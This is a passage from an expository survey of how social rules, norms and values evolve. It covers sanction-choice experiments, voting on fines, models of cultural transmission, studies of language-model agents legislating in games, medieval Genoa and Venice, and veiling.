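Legal systems differ in that people can't simply stop playing, since courts and police enforce the law. But judges and police officers must also be willing to follow the rules that give them their powers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a legal system ultimately rests on a rule that its officials accept in practice, not on a further law. For those who see rules as equilibria, the regress stops at a convention in which each official follows the highest rule because the others do. At the firm, it stops when the partners all treat the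 partnership agreement as binding, usually without thinking about it.

People can also leave a group instead of changing its rules. An associate who hates suits can take a job elsewhere even if there is no procedure for changing the dress code.

### Voting with their feet

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment on this kind of choice in 2006. It is also the first chapter of Gürerk's thesis, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007). Seven groups of 12 people played 30 rounds. In each round, everyone first joined one of two communities, only one of which let its members reward and punish each other. Everyone then received 20 units and decided how many to put into their community's fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Finally, everyone received another 20 units. In the sanctioning community,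 a member could spend one of these to take 3 units from another member or to give another member 1.

Each person ends the round with 52 units if everyone contributes everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes. But in a community of twelve where the other eleven contribute everything, a person gains about 17 units by contributing nothing. Six units of punishment reduce the offender's earnings by 18, which is enough to cancel that gain.

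At first most people avoided sanctions:

| | Sanctioning community | Community without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of participants, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

The sanctioning community did badly at first because its members punished heavily. About 13 per cent of all participants contributed a lot in the first round and also paid to punish others. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning community earned more than free-riders in the other community, and people moved to the sanctioning one. Of those who moved, 80 per cent raised their contribution, and 27 per cent went straight from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Nearly two-thirds of newcomers started punishing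 at once, although they would have earned more by leaving that to others. By the last ten rounds the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep contributions up, and high contributors who punished earned about 1 per cent less than those who didn't.

Participants could choose only between two sets of rules that the experimenters had written, but neither set required anyone to contribute 20 units or to punish those who gave less. The members of the sanctioning community established that norm themselves. Gürerk also found that a community that could only punish did as well as one that could both punish and reward, while cooperation decayed in a community that could only reward.

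In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five laboratories, the main results held up on every criterion. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants were in the sanctioning community at the end, and in both Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than the others. The early reluctance did not reappear: more than half the participants in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round. The shift towards sanctions therefore seems reliable, at least among Europeans offered these two options, but the initial aversion to them may have been specific to the original sample.

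### A fine that works better when people chose it

People who move to a community with sanctions may be more cooperative to begin with, and a group that votes for a fine may likewise contain more people who would have cooperated anyway. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) presents a way to avoid this selection problem.

They put people in groups of four to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in changing pairs. Two cooperators got 50 points each and two defectors got 40 each. A lone defector got 60 and left the partner with 10. The group then voted on whether to cut the lone defector's payoff to 48 for ten more rounds. With the fine in place, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. If a player expects the partner to cooperate with probability $q$, cooperating pays when

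$$50q + 10(1-q) > 48q + 40(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ has to exceed about 94 per cent. The fine is therefore useful only to people who are almost sure of each other.

After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count it. If the vote didn't count, the computer imposed or withheld the fine at random. The players then learned whether their vote had counted and whether the fine applied. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether their group had chosen those payoffs. The fine raised cooperation 40 per cent more when the players had chosen it. This difference did not come from what the result of the vote revealed about the other players. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that when a group chooses the new game, its members may find it more natural to aim for the cooperative outcome.

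A later analysis, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the result in the same data using a different method, but found no such effect in a task where nobody's pay depended on other people's effort. This fits the idea that a vote helps people to coordinate. If so, a dress code that staff have voted for should be followed more widely than the same code from head office, because each of them can be more confident that the others will follow it. However, one experiment with an effect and one without are weak evidence for the coordination explanation.

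People also have to see the advantage of a rule before they will vote for it. In an experiment Dal Bó reports in *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, support for efficient rules may have depended on how well voters understood their situation.

### Rules that change the size of the group

The number of players is fixed in these experiments, but good rules can make a real group grow, and a larger group may need another way of making rules. In 2013, Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann modelled how good rules can make a group grow. As Powers and colleagues summarise the model, people live on patches of land linked by migration. *Asocial* people live for themselves, while *social* people agree on a rule and then either contribute to a shared good or don't.

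The rule is a single number $p$, the share of the good that the group uses to catch and punish those who don't contribute. The rest goes to technology such as irrigation. Children inherit a preferred value of $p$ from their parents, with occasional random changes, and the group's rule is the average of the values its social members prefer.

Each contributor produces an amount $B$ at a cost $C$, and everyone who takes part in making the rule loses $\iota$ in time. If $n_c$ people contribute and $n_d$ don't, their maximum growth rates are

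$$r_c = r_a - \iota - C, \qquad r_d = r_a - \iota - \frac{p\,n_c B}{n_d},$$

where $r_a$ is the rate for asocial people. Contributors therefore do better than non-contributors as long as

$$\frac{n_d}{n_c} < \frac{pB}{C}.$$

Suppose that each unit contributed produces nine units and that the group spends 15 per cent of what is produced on punishment. Players then do better by contributing as long as there are fewer than 1.35 non-contributors for each contributor. When there are fewer non-contributors, each of them receives a larger share of the punishment.

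The number of social people that a patch can support rises with the money left over for technology:

$$K = K_a + \beta\left[1 - e^{-\gamma(1-p)\,n_c B}\right].$$

Here $K_a$ is the number of people a patch could support without irrigation, $\beta$ is the largest possible increase in that number, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the increase comes. A group that spends too little on punishment fills up with non-contributors, and one that spends too much has too little left for irrigation. When patches started with about 20 people, social people displaced asocial ones and came to prefer spending 15 to 20 per cent on punishment. Their groups then grew to hundreds of people.

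This model passes all three tests for the longer loop between norms, payoffs and behaviour. The rule can take values that nobody held at the start, each value changes the payoffs, and the resulting births determine which preferences become common. But the only rule that can change is a budget share.

The group's fund pays for punishment, so nobody has to punish at a personal loss. Some real groups do this, such as the irrigation communities of Spain, where monitors could keep a third of any fine they collected. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, which describes a similar model, acknowledges that the model is simplified because players must punish when chosen, and so are never tempted to leave the job to others.

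Powers and colleagues replaced the average with a negotiation. Each person has a level of influence, meaning how stubborn and persuasive they are, which children also inherit. Members talk in turn and adjust their opinions until they nearly agree. This takes longer in bigger groups, and the time increases faster with group size when everyone has similar influence. Talking takes time away from farming, so longer negotiations leave people with fewer children.

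In the model, growing groups therefore went from equal influence to a hierarchy in which a few people had most of the say, under a wide range of conditions. A rule about punishment had made the group larger, which changed who made the rules. Equal influence is demanding among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, where all the men in a clan of a few hundred people have to reach agreement in clan meetings. The inequality in the model is in influence, not wealth, and members accept it because it saves time. The model doesn't cover leaders who take power by force.

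Seth Frey, who mapped the 144 games with Atkisson, also studied how size and rules are linked in real communities. In 2019 he and Robert Sumner published data on about 5,000 servers for Minecraft, an online building game in which whoever runs a server also governs it. These administrators can install small programs that enforce rules, for example by stopping players from wrecking each other's buildings. Successful large servers had more rules, covering more kinds of problem, and relied more on rules that gave administrators power, restrained bad behaviour or rationed the server's limited resources.

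This agrees with the model's prediction that power becomes concentrated as groups grow. But the data can't show whether good rules attracted the crowds or the crowds forced administrators to add rules. The mechanism also differs, since the players don't have to agree on anything and can go to another server, much as Gürerk's participants changed community.

### Language models as lawmakers

Project Sid (2024), by the company Altera, brought rule-making by artificial agents to wide attention. It placed up to about 1,000 agents, each run by a language model, in Minecraft. In one experiment, the experimenters gave a town a constitution that required residents to pay tax, a procedure for voting on amendments, and agents who campaigned for or against the tax. The residents voted, and the amount they paid shifted accordingly.

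Such restrictions are common. Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, complain that simulations with language models rarely include the breakdown of institutions or the renegotiation of values, and confine them to a narrow set of rules when they do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had groups of seven copies of a model play a version of Gürerk's experiment, with the same two communities. Copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 chose the sanctioning community more than 99 per cent of the time and contributed 18.7 units on average. Copies of OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose it 28 per cent of the time and contributed 5.4. The more cooperative models hardly punished anyone and mostly gave rewards, although rewards had failed to sustain cooperation among people. Their training may already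 have made these models cooperative, in which case the choice of institution had little effect.

A large group of agents with no procedure for making rules may not develop shared standards. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network where about 2.6 million agents post, comment and vote. The agents barely adapted to feedback or to one another, and no lasting leaders or common points of reference appeared. However, the study measured the wording and meaning of posts and did not look for rules.

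In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents follow a procedure modelled on Suber's game. They propose and defend legal rules for four invented cases about AI regulation, then vote, and the winning proposal earns 10 points. But the winning rules never take effect, so they can't change what the agents do next.

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let the rules affect behaviour. Six agents shared a fund like Gürerk's and started with a blank constitution. Every ten rounds each could propose two amendments, and those that won a majority went into every agent's instructions. For comparison, a search program tried out constitutions in advance and kept those that scored well when the experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5. Its best constitution told agents to contribute everything and to spend one unit on punishing anyone who didn't. Scores combine wealth, survival and the absence of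 conflict, with a maximum of about 0.6:

| Fund multiplied by | No constitution | Constitution by vote | Constitution by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, each unit put into the fund shrinks to 0.75 units, so a rule to contribute everything leaves the group worse off. The agents who voted could see the multiplier and wrote rules to suit it.

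Niranjani and colleagues report that the voting agents never proposed punishment in 30 runs across three games, and attribute this to a self-governing group's reluctance to sanction its own members. Yet their list of typical rules from these votes includes a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions. The penalty was only text in the agents' instructions, and the game never deducted it. The voting instructions also told the agents to consider stability and cooperation, so their aims were not entirely their own.

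The study closest to real legislation is Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, in which five agents fish a lake for 12 rounds. After each catch the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, and any agent that gets less than 7 units in a round drops out unless it has savings. Agents write laws as short computer programs, and the system tests each one on a copy of the lake and shows the likely effects before the agents vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal it.

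With a capacity of 100, the lake yielded 50 units a round, and five agents needed 35. The group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5 per cent of runs without laws and 75 per cent of runs with them. That gain could be chance, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the capacity fell to 56, the lake yielded only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. The group then had to remove a member or live on savings, and making laws hardly helped. With laws, 2.5 per cent of runs succeeded, compared with none without them.

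The agents did propose the remedy. Laws to expel a member named on the ballot made up 17 per cent of all proposals, but fewer than 2 per cent of them passed. Rehm then took one such law and varied only what the voters saw. When the ballot named a member to be removed immediately, 8 per cent of votes were in favour. When the removal would come in a later round and the ballot named nobody, 55 per cent were in favour, although most voters mentioned the removal in their reasons. If the ballot didn't name the future victim, agents approved the law about equally often whether they or another agent would be removed. If it did, their support was 37 percentage points lower when they were the victim. The five Nomic players could likewise accept a harmful rule as long as they didn't know whom it would harm.

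Whether these laws were new depends on the level of detail. The instructions listed six things that a law could change: catch limits, individual accounts, the common treasury, the penalty for overfishing, the maximum group size and each agent's membership. Expulsion was therefore possible from the start. But the agents decided when a law should apply and to whom, and combined the six options in ways that Rehm had not specified. Their laws changed the payoffs, and they could respond to the results with further laws, so the whole loop could run within a single game.

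Under severe scarcity, adding one sentence about duty to the community to Rehm's instructions led agents to approve their own removal 91 per cent of the time, while a sentence about self-interest lowered that rate to 2.5 per cent.

Suber doubted that a computer program could keep track of a game of Nomic, because the program would need constant rewriting as the rules changed. Rehm's system avoids this problem by not letting agents change the higher levels. They can amend or repeal any law they have passed, but they can't change the majority vote or add a seventh item to the list. Rehm also tried a voting rule under which one agent could enact laws alone, but the agents had no say in that change.

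## How values and institutions change each other

Adding one sentence about values affected how Rehm's agents voted. People's values also affect which rules they accept, but those values change slowly, often over generations, and partly in response to the rules people live under. Most of the models so far leave this out because their players want the same things throughout.

### What parents pass on

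Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, modelled how values pass from parents to children. Suppose some people in a town value formal dress (trait $a$) and the rest value casual dress (trait $b$). Every parent has one child, who starts with no preference. Parents can put effort into passing on their taste, for example by spending time with the child or choosing its school. They succeed with probability $d_a$ if they have trait $a$ and $d_b$ if they have trait $b$. If they fail, the child copies a random person in the town.

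Let $q$ be the share of people with trait $a$. Adding up the children who acquire it from each kind of family gives the share in the next generation:

$$q\,[d_a+(1-d_a)q] + (1-q)(1-d_b)\,q = q + q(1-q)(d_a-d_b).$$

The change, $q(1-q)(d_a-d_b)$, has the same form as the replicator equation, with the parents' efforts in place of payoffs.

Parents make an effort because of what Bisin and Verdier call *imperfect empathy*. They want their children to do well, but they judge how well a child is doing by their own tastes. Let $V_a$ be what a formal parent loses if the child grows up casual, and $V_b$ what a casual parent loses in the opposite case. Suppose that success with probability $d$ takes effort worth $d^2/2$. A formal parent's effort matters only if the child would otherwise have copied a casual person, which has probability $1-q$. The best choices are therefore $d_a = (1-q)V_a$ and $d_b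 = qV_b$. These are equal, and the share stops changing, when

$$q = \frac{V_a}{V_a+V_b}.$$

If $V_a$ is 0.6 and $V_b$ is 0.4, the town settles at 60 per cent formal:

| Share who value formal dress | Effort of formal parents | Effort of casual parents | Share in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.04 | 14.5% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 36.3% |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.36 | 87.3% |

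Parents in a small minority try hardest, since their children will otherwise almost certainly pick up the other taste outside the home. Parents in a large majority can rely on the town to pass on their taste. Both tastes therefore survive, unlike in the office, where people copied whoever did better and one style always took over. The change is also slow. Starting from 10 per cent, formal taste takes eight generations, or about two centuries, to become the majority taste.

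The result depends on the family and the town being substitutes. In another version of the model, a child takes the parent's trait directly only if the parent's effort succeeds and a randomly chosen role model has the same trait. Minority parents then get little help from outside the family and give up. With the same figures of 0.6 and 0.4, formal taste dies out if it starts below 40 per cent and takes over if it starts above. So parents with the same feelings can produce either a lasting mixture or complete uniformity, depending on how children learn.

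Bisin and Verdier also conclude that parents put too much effort into raising children like themselves, since the efforts of formal and casual parents partly cancel out. When 60 per cent of people are formal, the efforts cancel completely, and the shares would stay the same if nobody tried. But this argument counts only the effort saved. If formal parents stopped trying, their chance of having a formal child would fall from about 70 to 60 per cent, a loss worth twice the effort they saved. The loss is just as large for casual parents.

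Economists have since used models of this kind to study customs such as veiling. According to Bisin and Verdier (2025), in *Economic Models of Cultural Transmission*, evolutionary anthropologists build on the same basic model but take a very different approach. In the anthropologists' early versions, the modeller fixed how strongly parents influence their children. In the economists' models, parents choose this themselves, so a law or a payment can change which values they pass on.

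### Paying for a virtue

Suppose a town pays people to help clear snow from its streets. In *Incentives, Socialization, and Civic Preferences*, Hwang and Bowles (2017) ask what such a subsidy does to the next generation's values. In their model, some people, called *Civics*, always help because they think it is right. Everyone else helps only if the subsidy and the esteem of others outweigh the effort. Neighbours can't see anyone's motives, so the esteem a helper earns is the probability that a helper is a Civic. That esteem falls when the subsidy brings in people who help only for the reward.

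Parents in this model go by how well they expect a child to do as an adult, counting both esteem and material payoffs. Take a town where 40 per cent are Civics, the burden of helping is spread evenly between 0 and 2 units, and full esteem is worth 1 unit. Their equations then give these results:

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-civics who help | 33% | 53% |
| Probability that a helper is a Civic | 67% | 56% |
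| Material disadvantage of being a Civic | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Esteem advantage of being a Civic | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Net disadvantage of being a Civic | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The subsidy makes being a Civic less of a sacrifice, but it also takes away some of the honour. If the honour had stayed the same, the net disadvantage would have fallen almost to zero. Hwang and Bowles call this loss of honour *cultural crowding out*, to distinguish it from a payment's immediate effect on the motives of people whose values are already formed.

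In Hwang and Bowles's model, crowding out weakens the intended effect of a subsidy but never reverses it. They note that payments do sometimes backfire, which the model can't explain. They also prove that being a Civic never yields a higher payoff than not being one, however much people value esteem, so parents alone can't sustain civic values and schools or other public institutions have to help. A planner who foresees the crowding out may need to offer larger subsidies. These results are theoretical, and the size of the effect in real families is still unknown.

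### Power and values

In Hwang and Bowles's model, a planner chooses the subsidy from outside. Bisin and Verdier (2024), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, let values and political power change each other. Their society consists of two groups, such as an elite and the workers. One group is united in its values, and the other is divided between two traits, which a share $q$ and a share $1-q$ of its members hold. The government chooses a policy, such as a tax rate, to maximise

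$$W = (1-\beta)\,u + \beta\,[\,q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\,].$$

Here $u$ is the utility of the united group, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities of the two types in the divided group, and the weight $\beta$ is the divided group's political power. Bisin and Verdier use the formula to describe the outcome of political bargaining, not to recommend one.

The government can't commit to a tax rate in advance. It takes people's work as given when it sets the tax, so it ignores that high taxes discourage work. Even the people in power may end up worse off than if they had committed to a lower rate. But they can hand some power to people who want lower taxes. Power therefore shifts each period in whichever direction brings policy closer to what the people now in power would commit to if they could. Policy in turn changes what each type of parent loses if a child takes the other trait. This moves the resting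 point of $q$, which is again one parental loss divided by the sum of the two.

Culture and institutions are *complements* if more power for the divided group spreads a trait that brings the group still more power. They are *substitutes* if the trait's spread reduces the group's power. Suppose that a reform would raise the group's power by 10 percentage points if values stayed fixed. Suppose also that each extra point of power spreads the trait by half a point, and that each extra point of the trait changes power by half a point in one direction or the other:

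| | Change in power with values fixed | Total change in power |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 10 | 10 / (1 − 0.25) = 13.3 |
| Substitutes | 10 | 10 / (1 + 0.25) = 8 |

Bisin and Verdier call the proportional difference the *cultural multiplier*, which is +33 per cent for the complements and −20 per cent for the substitutes. If complements reinforce each other too strongly, the society has no stable intermediate balance and moves to an extreme. Substitutes can overshoot and swing back and forth before settling.

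In one example, an elite taxes workers and keeps the money. Some of the elite are aristocrats, who prize leisure and never work, and the rest are bourgeois, who have the same tastes as workers. If the elite gives workers some power, taxes fall and workers work more. Lower taxes also give aristocrats less reason to raise their children to be idle, and an elite with more bourgeois members is more willing to share power. But if taxes already keep workers at the edge of survival, a higher tax makes them work harder, because they still have to eat. The elite then gains little from sharing power, and heavy taxation can last indefinitely. Two countries with the same economy can end up very different because one began with a larger bourgeoisie or a less powerful elite.

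In their other example, the elite are officials who divert part of public spending, and some workers have civic values that lead them to volunteer and monitor officials. Giving workers more power spreads these values. As the values spread, monitoring partly substitutes for formal power, and workers' share of power declines. Part of the gain from a democratic reform can therefore disappear. Bisin and Verdier mention that civic spirit declined in southern Italy after an electoral reform in 1912 gave more people the vote. That case fits the example awkwardly, because in the example more power for workers makes civic values more common.

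People in these models don't foresee that today's change in power will lead to further changes. Bisin and Verdier defend this assumption, which seems strange for politicians, by citing the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who found that most transitions to democracy resulted from miscalculation. When Bisin and Verdier let people look one step ahead, power shifted more slowly but could still end up divided the same way.

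Nobody had estimated the size of a cultural multiplier when Bisin and Verdier wrote, but historical studies give some evidence of its sign. Culture and institutions seem to have offset each other in the Kuba Kingdom of seventeenth-century Central Africa, and later under forced rubber collection in the Congo Free State. They seem to have reinforced each other under forced mining labour in sixteenth-century Peru and Bolivia.

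Thresholds make measurement harder. Suppose three countries receive the same push towards democracy. The first would have become democratic anyway, the second is too far from the threshold for the push to matter, and the third is close enough that the push makes it democratic. A comparison across countries measures the effect only on the third, and a researcher who treated that as the effect on a typical country would be badly wrong.

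This model captures much of the longer feedback loop between values and institutions over generations. Policies change payoffs, payoffs change which values parents pass on, and those values change who sets policy. The modeller still fixes the two traits in advance, so a society in the model can't develop a third.

### Institutions that strengthen or undermine themselves

In Bisin and Verdier's model, power and values adjust a little in every period, but real institutions often look unchanged for decades and then collapse. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, explain this with quasi-parameters. These are conditions, such as wealth, group loyalty or population size, that people can treat as fixed from day to day but that the institution gradually alters.

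People go on behaving as before while a quasi-parameter changes because they may not be able to observe the change or understand what it implies. They also have limited attention and save it by relying on familiar rules. Even those who notice the change may keep to the old pattern because they expect others to. People therefore change their behaviour only when the old pattern is no longer in their interest, and from outside the shift in behaviour looks like a sudden crisis.

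An institution is *self-reinforcing* if its effects widen the range of circumstances in which people would keep to it, and *self-undermining* if they narrow that range. Either can happen without any visible change in behaviour. Reinforcement doesn't require rising payoffs. State pensions, for example, lengthen lives and give people less reason to have many children, so there are more pensioners for each worker and each pensioner can expect less. Support for the pension still grows, because there are more pensioners to vote for it.

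Greif and Laitin's main example compares medieval Genoa and Venice, two trading cities run by powerful clans. From about 1096, elected consuls from the leading clans governed Genoa, and peace between the clans rested on mutual deterrence. Each clan would have seized the city if it had not feared its rivals' strength. Cooperation made Genoa richer, which gave each clan more reason to seize it.

Simple numbers, chosen only for illustration, show the effect. Suppose that a clan that attacks has an even chance of winning control of the city:

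| Period | Value of controlling Genoa | Expected gain from attacking | Expected loss from attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1154 | 50 | 25 | 30 | Peace |
| 1154–1164, emperor threatens the city | 70 | 35 | 50 | Peace |
| After 1164, threat gone | 70 | 35 | 30 | War |

From 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy. A divided Genoa would have been easy to conquer, so the clans kept the peace, and trade expanded. When civil wars in Germany distracted the emperor in 1164, Genoa faced no more outside danger than before 1154, but it was now much richer, and each clan had more to gain by controlling it. The clans fought for decades, and the war of 1189 to 1194 nearly destroyed the city.

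In 1194 the emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to accept a new arrangement. Each year the city hired an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern with his own soldiers and judges. He received his high pay only at the end of his term, and a clan that seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so he could credibly threaten to fight any clan that tried. This restored order for a time, but it still relied on a balance of force, and the clans went on fortifying their districts, recruiting followers and teaching their children to avenge insults. Families joined under common surnames in alliances called *alberghi*, about thirty of which dominated the city by the fifteenth century. The commoners, whom the clans had courted as followers, became a faction of their own, and eventually the podestà could no longer maintain the balance of force.

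Venice also had clans that fought over the office of doge, the head of state. In the eleventh century, as Byzantine naval power declined and cooperation became more profitable, the Venetians began to limit what a clan could gain by controlling the office. From 1172 the doge could not act against his councillors' advice. To choose a new doge, the Great Council drew a committee of thirty by lot, then held nine more rounds of lots and selection before presenting a candidate to the assembly. No committee could include two members of one family. All the important clans received a share of offices and profits, so each had a reason to join the others against any clan that tried to take over. Clans gained little from private towers or armed followers, and they became less important over time.

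The comparison illustrates the theory well but is a weak test of it. It involves only two cities, which differed from the start. Greif and Laitin suggest Venice probably had a more equal distribution of wealth and arms among its clans and a series of able leaders, and either could explain part of its later stability. Their claims about whether people felt loyal to their clan or their city are also tentative. They offer a second comparison, of ethnic divisions in Nigeria and Estonia, but it relies on projecting trends forward.

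### Wanting what others want

Adults also influence each other's values. The economist Timur Kuran described norms that survive although most people privately dislike them, because shame or fear of the police stops anyone from saying so. If such a norm lasts long enough, people may come to want what it requires. This change is hard to model in standard game theory, which defines a player by fixed preferences.

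*Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) uses *conditional game theory*, in which what people want can depend on what others want. Analysing such a game takes three steps. In *socialisation*, each player states preferences in the form "if you wanted this, I would want that". In *diffusion*, these influences pass back and forth through the group until they settle. In *deduction*, the players play an ordinary game with the resulting preferences.

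Suppose that Ann would put a weight of 0.9 on formal dress if Ben preferred it, and 0.3 if he preferred casual dress. Ben's weights in the same two cases are 0.8 and 0.4. If $a$ and $b$ are the weights they end up with, then

$$a = 0.3 + 0.6\,b, \qquad b = 0.4 + 0.4\,a,$$

which gives Ann about 0.71 and Ben about 0.68. They reach these values whatever preferences they start from. The method borrows its arithmetic from probability theory, where conditional beliefs combine in the same way.

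Ross and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation. Four players with $50 each could put $50, $25 or nothing into a common fund, and the norm was to give $25. Every dollar in the fund returned 50 cents to each player, so a player who gave $25 lost $12.50. In the comparison population, players followed the norm only if the previous average had been exactly $25 and they cared enough about the norm to accept that loss. The simulation drew each player's concern from a range centred on the minimum needed to accept the loss, so the chance that all four cared enough was one in sixteen. In the other population, social influence occasionally multiplied the concern of players who expected the rest to comply, usually by 2.5 or 3.

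Over 100 runs of 50 rounds each, the comparison population produced between 105 and 194 instances of compliance. With social influence, the count ranged from 147 to 4,653, depending on the settings, and influence had almost no effect if the multiplier was much below 2.2. Because the modellers chose the multiplier, the result shows that the method can represent social influence but does not measure how strong that influence is among people. Ross and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, not an empirical theory. The norm's content also stays fixed at $25, and only people's attachment to it changes.

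### Tight and loose cultures

Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, let people change their minds about what is right as well. Two neighbours face a snowdrift across a shared drive. Clearing it is worth $b$ to each and takes work $c$, which they split if both help. Each neighbour also states whether people ought to help. A person's utility is

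$$(1-\psi)\times\text{material payoff} + \psi\,[(1-\tau)\,C + \tau(\theta D + (1-\theta) I)].$$

The term $C$ is 1 if the person's statement matches their own action, and otherwise 0. Similarly, $D$ is 1 if it matches the other's action, and $I$ is 1 if it matches the other's statement. The weight $\psi$ is how much the person cares about norms, $\tau$ is how much they value conformity over consistency, and $\theta$ is how much they go by what others do rather than what others say. People copy these weights, along with actions and beliefs, from others with higher utility, and sometimes change one slightly at random.

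Researchers call a culture *tight* if people behave as its norms require. Zimmaro and colleagues measure tightness by multiplying the probability that two people express the same belief by the probability that one person's action fits another's belief. In a large population where a share $P$ help and a share $Q$ say that one should, this is

$$T = [\,Q^2+(1-Q)^2\,]\times[\,PQ+(1-P)(1-Q)\,].$$

If everyone approves of helping, $T$ is 1 when everyone helps and 0.6 when only 60 per cent do. In a town where half the people help, half don't, and all act on their own beliefs, $T$ is 0.25. $T$ is also 1 in a town where nobody helps and everyone thinks that is right, so a tight culture isn't necessarily cooperative.

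When helping became harder to justify materially, simulated populations became tighter but helped less, and they were more likely to split into groups. With $b = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, about 65 per cent of people ended up caring almost entirely about norms, believing in helping and always helping. Another 34 per cent cared almost entirely about material payoffs and hardly ever helped. This second group's stated views on helping drifted at random because those views didn't affect their utility.

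The proportions follow from the utilities. People who care only about acting on their beliefs always get a utility of 1. Those who care only about payoffs get 1.5 when they meet a helper and 0 otherwise, so the two groups do equally well when two-thirds of the town are helpers. A weakness of the model is that people can become more successful simply by learning to want what they already have, and others then copy them. But nobody can see how satisfied a neighbour is, and it isn't clear that satisfaction with one's principles and satisfaction with a cleared drive can be measured on one scale.

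The model comes close to the longer loop. Beliefs about what people ought to do affect utility, utility affects what people do and believe, and those actions and beliefs affect everybody's utility in the next round. People can hold only two beliefs, for helping or against it. Zimmaro and colleagues analyze the model mathematically and simulate 100 people, but they don't fit it to data. They do point to facts that a good model should explain. Researchers have linked tight cultures to a history of threats, and every society eventually faces threats, yet many tight cultures have become looser over time.

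## Veiling: a dress convention tested against the theory

Most of these models have never been compared with detailed data on a real dress custom, but models of veiling are an exception. Veiling refers to many kinds of concealing dress worn by Muslim women, from a headscarf to the burqa, which covers the whole body and the face. Veiled women were a rare sight in Cairo in 1969, but by 2000, according to one informal count, more than 80 per cent of women there wore some head covering. At one large Indonesian university, the share of Muslim women students who covered their heads rose from under 3 per cent in the late 1970s to over 60 per cent in 2002.

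In many countries, the rise in veiling seems to have started among educated city women who worked outside the home, the group that many observers expected to give up the veil first. *Veiling* (Carvalho, 2013) presents a model to explain this.

### Temptation and disapproval

In Carvalho's model, a share $q$ of a community holds religious values and the rest hold secular ones. Each woman chooses a degree of veiling $v$ between 0 and 1. Veiling imposes a burden $c(v)$, such as discomfort or harassment, which rises ever more steeply with $v$. She then has a chance $p(1-v)$ of doing something that her religion forbids, such as drinking, where $p$ depends on her surroundings and is high in a mixed workplace and low at home. Veiling reduces this chance because it reminds her of her principles and changes how other people behave towards her. One American woman told an interviewer that since her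 conversion nobody had offered her a drink, so she no longer needed the strength to refuse.

A secular woman gains $\lambda_s > 0$ from the forbidden act. A religious woman regrets it, so her payoff $\lambda_r$ is negative. Everyone else in the community then judges the act by their own values, and she cares about their opinion whether or not she shares it. For a woman of type $i$, the payoff is

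$$U_i = p(1-v)\,[\,\lambda_i + q\lambda_r + (1-q)\lambda_s\,] - c(v).$$

She increases her veiling until the next small step costs as much as it brings, which happens when

$$c'(v) = -p\,[\,\lambda_i + q\lambda_r + (1-q)\lambda_s\,].$$

If the right-hand side is negative, she doesn't veil at all.

Suppose that the religious woman's regret is 2, the secular woman's enjoyment is 1, and the cost of veiling is $c(v) = -v - \ln(1-v)$. The right-hand side is then $p(1+3q)$ for a religious woman and $p(3q-2)$ for a secular one, which leads to these choices:

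| Share of community with religious values | Surroundings | Religious woman's veiling | Secular woman's veiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Home ($p = 0.1$) | 0.16 | 0 |
| 30% | Mixed workplace ($p = 0.5$) | 0.49 | 0 |
| 90% | Home ($p = 0.1$) | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 90% | Mixed workplace ($p = 0.5$) | 0.65 | 0.26 |

A community's disapproval and the temptations of a woman's surroundings each matter more when the other is strong. The demand for veiling is therefore highest among women from religious communities who study or work in secular places. The veil lets them take a job there without losing their reputation at home.

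Social pressure can also change direction as the religious share of the community grows. When fewer than a third of the community are religious, its members on balance approve of the forbidden act, and a woman who veils gives up some of their approval. Above a third they disapprove on balance, and above two-thirds even secular women veil. In general, the switch from approval to disapproval comes at a religious share of $q = \lambda_s/(\lambda_s - \lambda_r)$, so a small religious minority can make the community disapprove on balance if its members feel strongly enough.

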